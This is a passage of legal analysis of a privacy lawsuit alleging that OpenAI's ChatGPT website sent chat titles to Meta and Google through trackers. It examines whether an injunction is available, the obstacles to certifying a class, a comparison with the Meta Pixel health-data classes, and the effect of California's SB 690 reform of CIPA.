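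To get an injunction, Couture must show she faces a real threat of future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court denied an injunction against police chokeholds to a man officers had choked, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. He could still seek damages for the past harm.

OpenAI can argue that the threat is gone because it removed the trackers that collected titles. The timing may help Couture, since tests by Bekos and colleagues suggest that the code was still running on or near the day she sued. Under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company that stops the challenged conduct after a lawsuit begins has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. OpenAI could restore a tracker with a few lines of code, and its current policy lets it share some data with marketing partners. However, OpenAI also says that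 it doesn't share conversations with those partners, which supports its argument.

To seek an injunction, Couture would also have to say that she intends to keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI may reply that she now knows about the trackers and can avoid them. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), where a shopper alleged that wipes were falsely labeled as flushable. The shopper could seek an injunction because she wanted to buy the wipes again and had no way to trust the label. Similarly, a ChatGPT user can't easily tell what the page is sending.

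Federal courts normally grant an injunction only if money would not be an adequate remedy. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), the Ninth Circuit applied a version of this rule against a consumer who wanted restitution under California law. OpenAI could argue that $5,000 for every future violation is more than adequate. That argument is not very strong, because damages compensate for a disclosure after it has happened, and a person who wants to keep a diagnosis from Meta would usually prefer that Meta never receive it.

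### Differences among millions of users

Huff must certify a class before Couture can represent it. Couture's claims must be typical of the other members' claims. For damages, questions common to all members must also predominate over those a court would have to answer person by person. The rule for injunctions is looser because one order can protect everyone.

Most lawsuits over website tracking have not reached this stage. Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen warn in *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* (2026) that plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss still face substantial obstacles.

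Some questions in Couture have the same answer for every class member. OpenAI ran one website, and whether a script counts as a device does not depend on who was using the browser. Whether Google could use titles for its own purposes also has the same answer for everyone, unless OpenAI changed its settings during the class period.

Consent is the biggest obstacle to class certification. Users joined at different times and saw different screens, some had no account, and some refused cookies. In the *Gmail Litigation*, Judge Koh refused to certify classes in 2014 because people could have learned about Google's email scanning from many sources, including news reports, and a person who knew and kept using Gmail might have consented. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to certify a damages class in *Brown* in 2022 for a similar reason, but she allowed a class for an injunction. She also refused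 to certify a class in *Calhoun* in 2025.

OpenAI has partly undermined this argument by relying on its written policies. If it claims that everyone consented by accepting the same document, Huff can interpret that document once for everyone. OpenAI would do better at this stage with evidence of what particular users knew, such as records of who read its help pages on advertising or changed their marketing settings. News coverage of the lawsuit may also count against users who kept chatting afterward.

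Users also differ in whether their browsers blocked the trackers. Some browsers do so by default, and some Chrome users install software that does the same. A user whose browser blocked the code has no claim, but OpenAI's records may not show which users these were. The identifiers that reached Meta also depended on whether the user was logged in to Facebook.

The independent tests suggest that the data sent also varied with whether the user was logged in or paying and whether the chat was private. Titles differ in how much they reveal, which affects standing as well as whether they count as "contents." Under *TransUnion*, every class member must have a concrete injury to recover damages. A member who asked only about the Super Bowl may not have one, and sorting millions of titles into private and trivial requires looking at them. Software could probably do the sorting, but it would have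 to read class members' chats, repeating the kind of intrusion they are suing over.

ECPA's "may," which makes damages discretionary, can also make it harder to certify a damages class. In *Campbell v. Facebook* (2016), the case about scanning private messages, the judge refused to certify one partly because many members had suffered little or no harm, so deciding who deserved the full statutory sum would have required individual judgments. She did certify a class for an injunction, and the settlement gave users a short notice on a Facebook help page but no money.

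Bursor & Fisher could reduce these problems by proposing a narrower class. It might include only Californians who were logged in to both Facebook and a free ChatGPT account, used Chrome, and had at least one title sent to Meta after May 13, 2025. Meta's records might identify them. The lawyers would give up most of the class but keep the people with the strongest claims. This would work only if Couture is one of them, and her original complaint doesn't say which browser she used or whether she paid for ChatGPT.

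The larger class has a separate difficulty with the fourth count because privacy law varies between states. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit set aside a nationwide class under California consumer law because other states had different rules and an interest in applying them. OpenAI may also try to enforce the class waiver in its terms.

### The four classes against Meta

In the fall, a federal judge in California gave Couture a useful precedent by certifying four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their health information through trackers on health care providers' websites. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that the judge rejected Meta's argument that individual questions would predominate.

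IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026) reported the decision on November 4 and mentioned prescription data from apps as well as websites. Richards's *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action* (2026) described the sites as those of hospitals and doctors. The suit appears to be the *Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, which concerns hospitals' patient portals.

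The Meta plaintiffs had a harder task in one respect, because their data came from many providers, each with its own website and privacy notice, whereas Couture's case concerns one site. If a judge could find enough common questions across all those providers, the differences between ChatGPT users seem less of an obstacle to class treatment.

But the Meta classes consist of Facebook users, who all used the site under Meta's terms. Couture's proposed classes include people who never had a Facebook account. The data in the Meta case also varied less in how private it was, because it came from health care. Almost anyone would consider an appointment with an oncologist sensitive, while most people's messages to ChatGPT are about less sensitive matters.

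Certification is also weak evidence of who will win. The plaintiffs in *Torres v. Prudential* won certification and then lost the case. For OpenAI, beating a certified class would be better than defeating certification, because a judgment against a certified class normally binds every member who didn't opt out.

### SB 690 and the claim Couture did not bring

California's SB 690, as introduced by Senator Anna Caballero in 2025, would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's rules on wiretapping, recording and pen registers. The state's consumer privacy law defines business purposes to include analytics and some kinds of advertising, so OpenAI would have had a strong defense to both CIPA counts, though it would still have had to show that Meta's and Google's use of the titles fit the definition.

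The Senate passed that version 35 to 0, but it stalled in the Assembly. Caballero agreed to narrow it in the summer of 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the exemption "too blunt" and warned that it could shield real privacy violations. The committee was much more critical of suits under Section 638.51, the pen register provision, which people can bring over routine technical data. According to the bill's sponsors, one law firm had targeted about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento, with another lawyer as the plaintiff each time. The sponsors counted about 600 tracking suits in early 2025 and 4,000 by mid-2026.

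The committee distinguished those suits from cases under Sections 631 and 632, which it said "often involve highly offensive intrusions". Couture can quote this, but OpenAI can quote the same analysis, in which the committee concedes that courts find Section 631 difficult to apply to the internet.

Both houses passed the narrow version of SB 690 on August 28, 2026, with no votes against. The governor approved it on September 30, and it became Chapter 976 of the 2026 statutes, according to the official text and Digital Democracy's *SB 690* (2026). GovBuddy's summary still describes the abandoned exemption, so the official text below it is the more reliable source.

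From January 1, 2027, only the attorney general can bring Section 638.51 claims against website and app operators under the new law. The law also ends pending private claims in cases filed on or after January 1, 2025, but older cases can continue. The conduct remains illegal (WilmerHale, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026).

Couture did not sue under Section 638.51, so none of her counts is affected, but she has lost a fallback. Section 638.51 doesn't require contents, so it would have been the natural provision to add if Huff decides that a chat title or chat identifier is only record information. Couture filed in May 2026, within the two-year period, so amending her complaint to add that claim would be pointless.

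The law may also bring more cases like hers. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to Section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act, and they expect some to rewrite pending pen register claims as wiretap claims. More suits would lead to more rulings on what counts as the contents of a communication and when it is in transit, perhaps including a binding one from the Ninth Circuit before Couture's case ends.

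Lawmakers may return to Section 631 first. Caballero's spokesperson told CalMatters (2026) that the legislature will likely need to revisit the issue in a future session. WilmerHale reports that Governor Newsom wrote in his signing message that other old parts of CIPA are "also susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants".

A future bill could end Couture's California statutory claims even after she won at trial. The California Supreme Court held in *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977) that when the legislature repeals a purely statutory right without protecting pending cases, those cases end unless the judgment is final. SB 690 shows that lawmakers are willing to apply such a change to pending cases. Couture's claim under the California Constitution would survive, because the legislature cannot repeal a constitutional right by statute.
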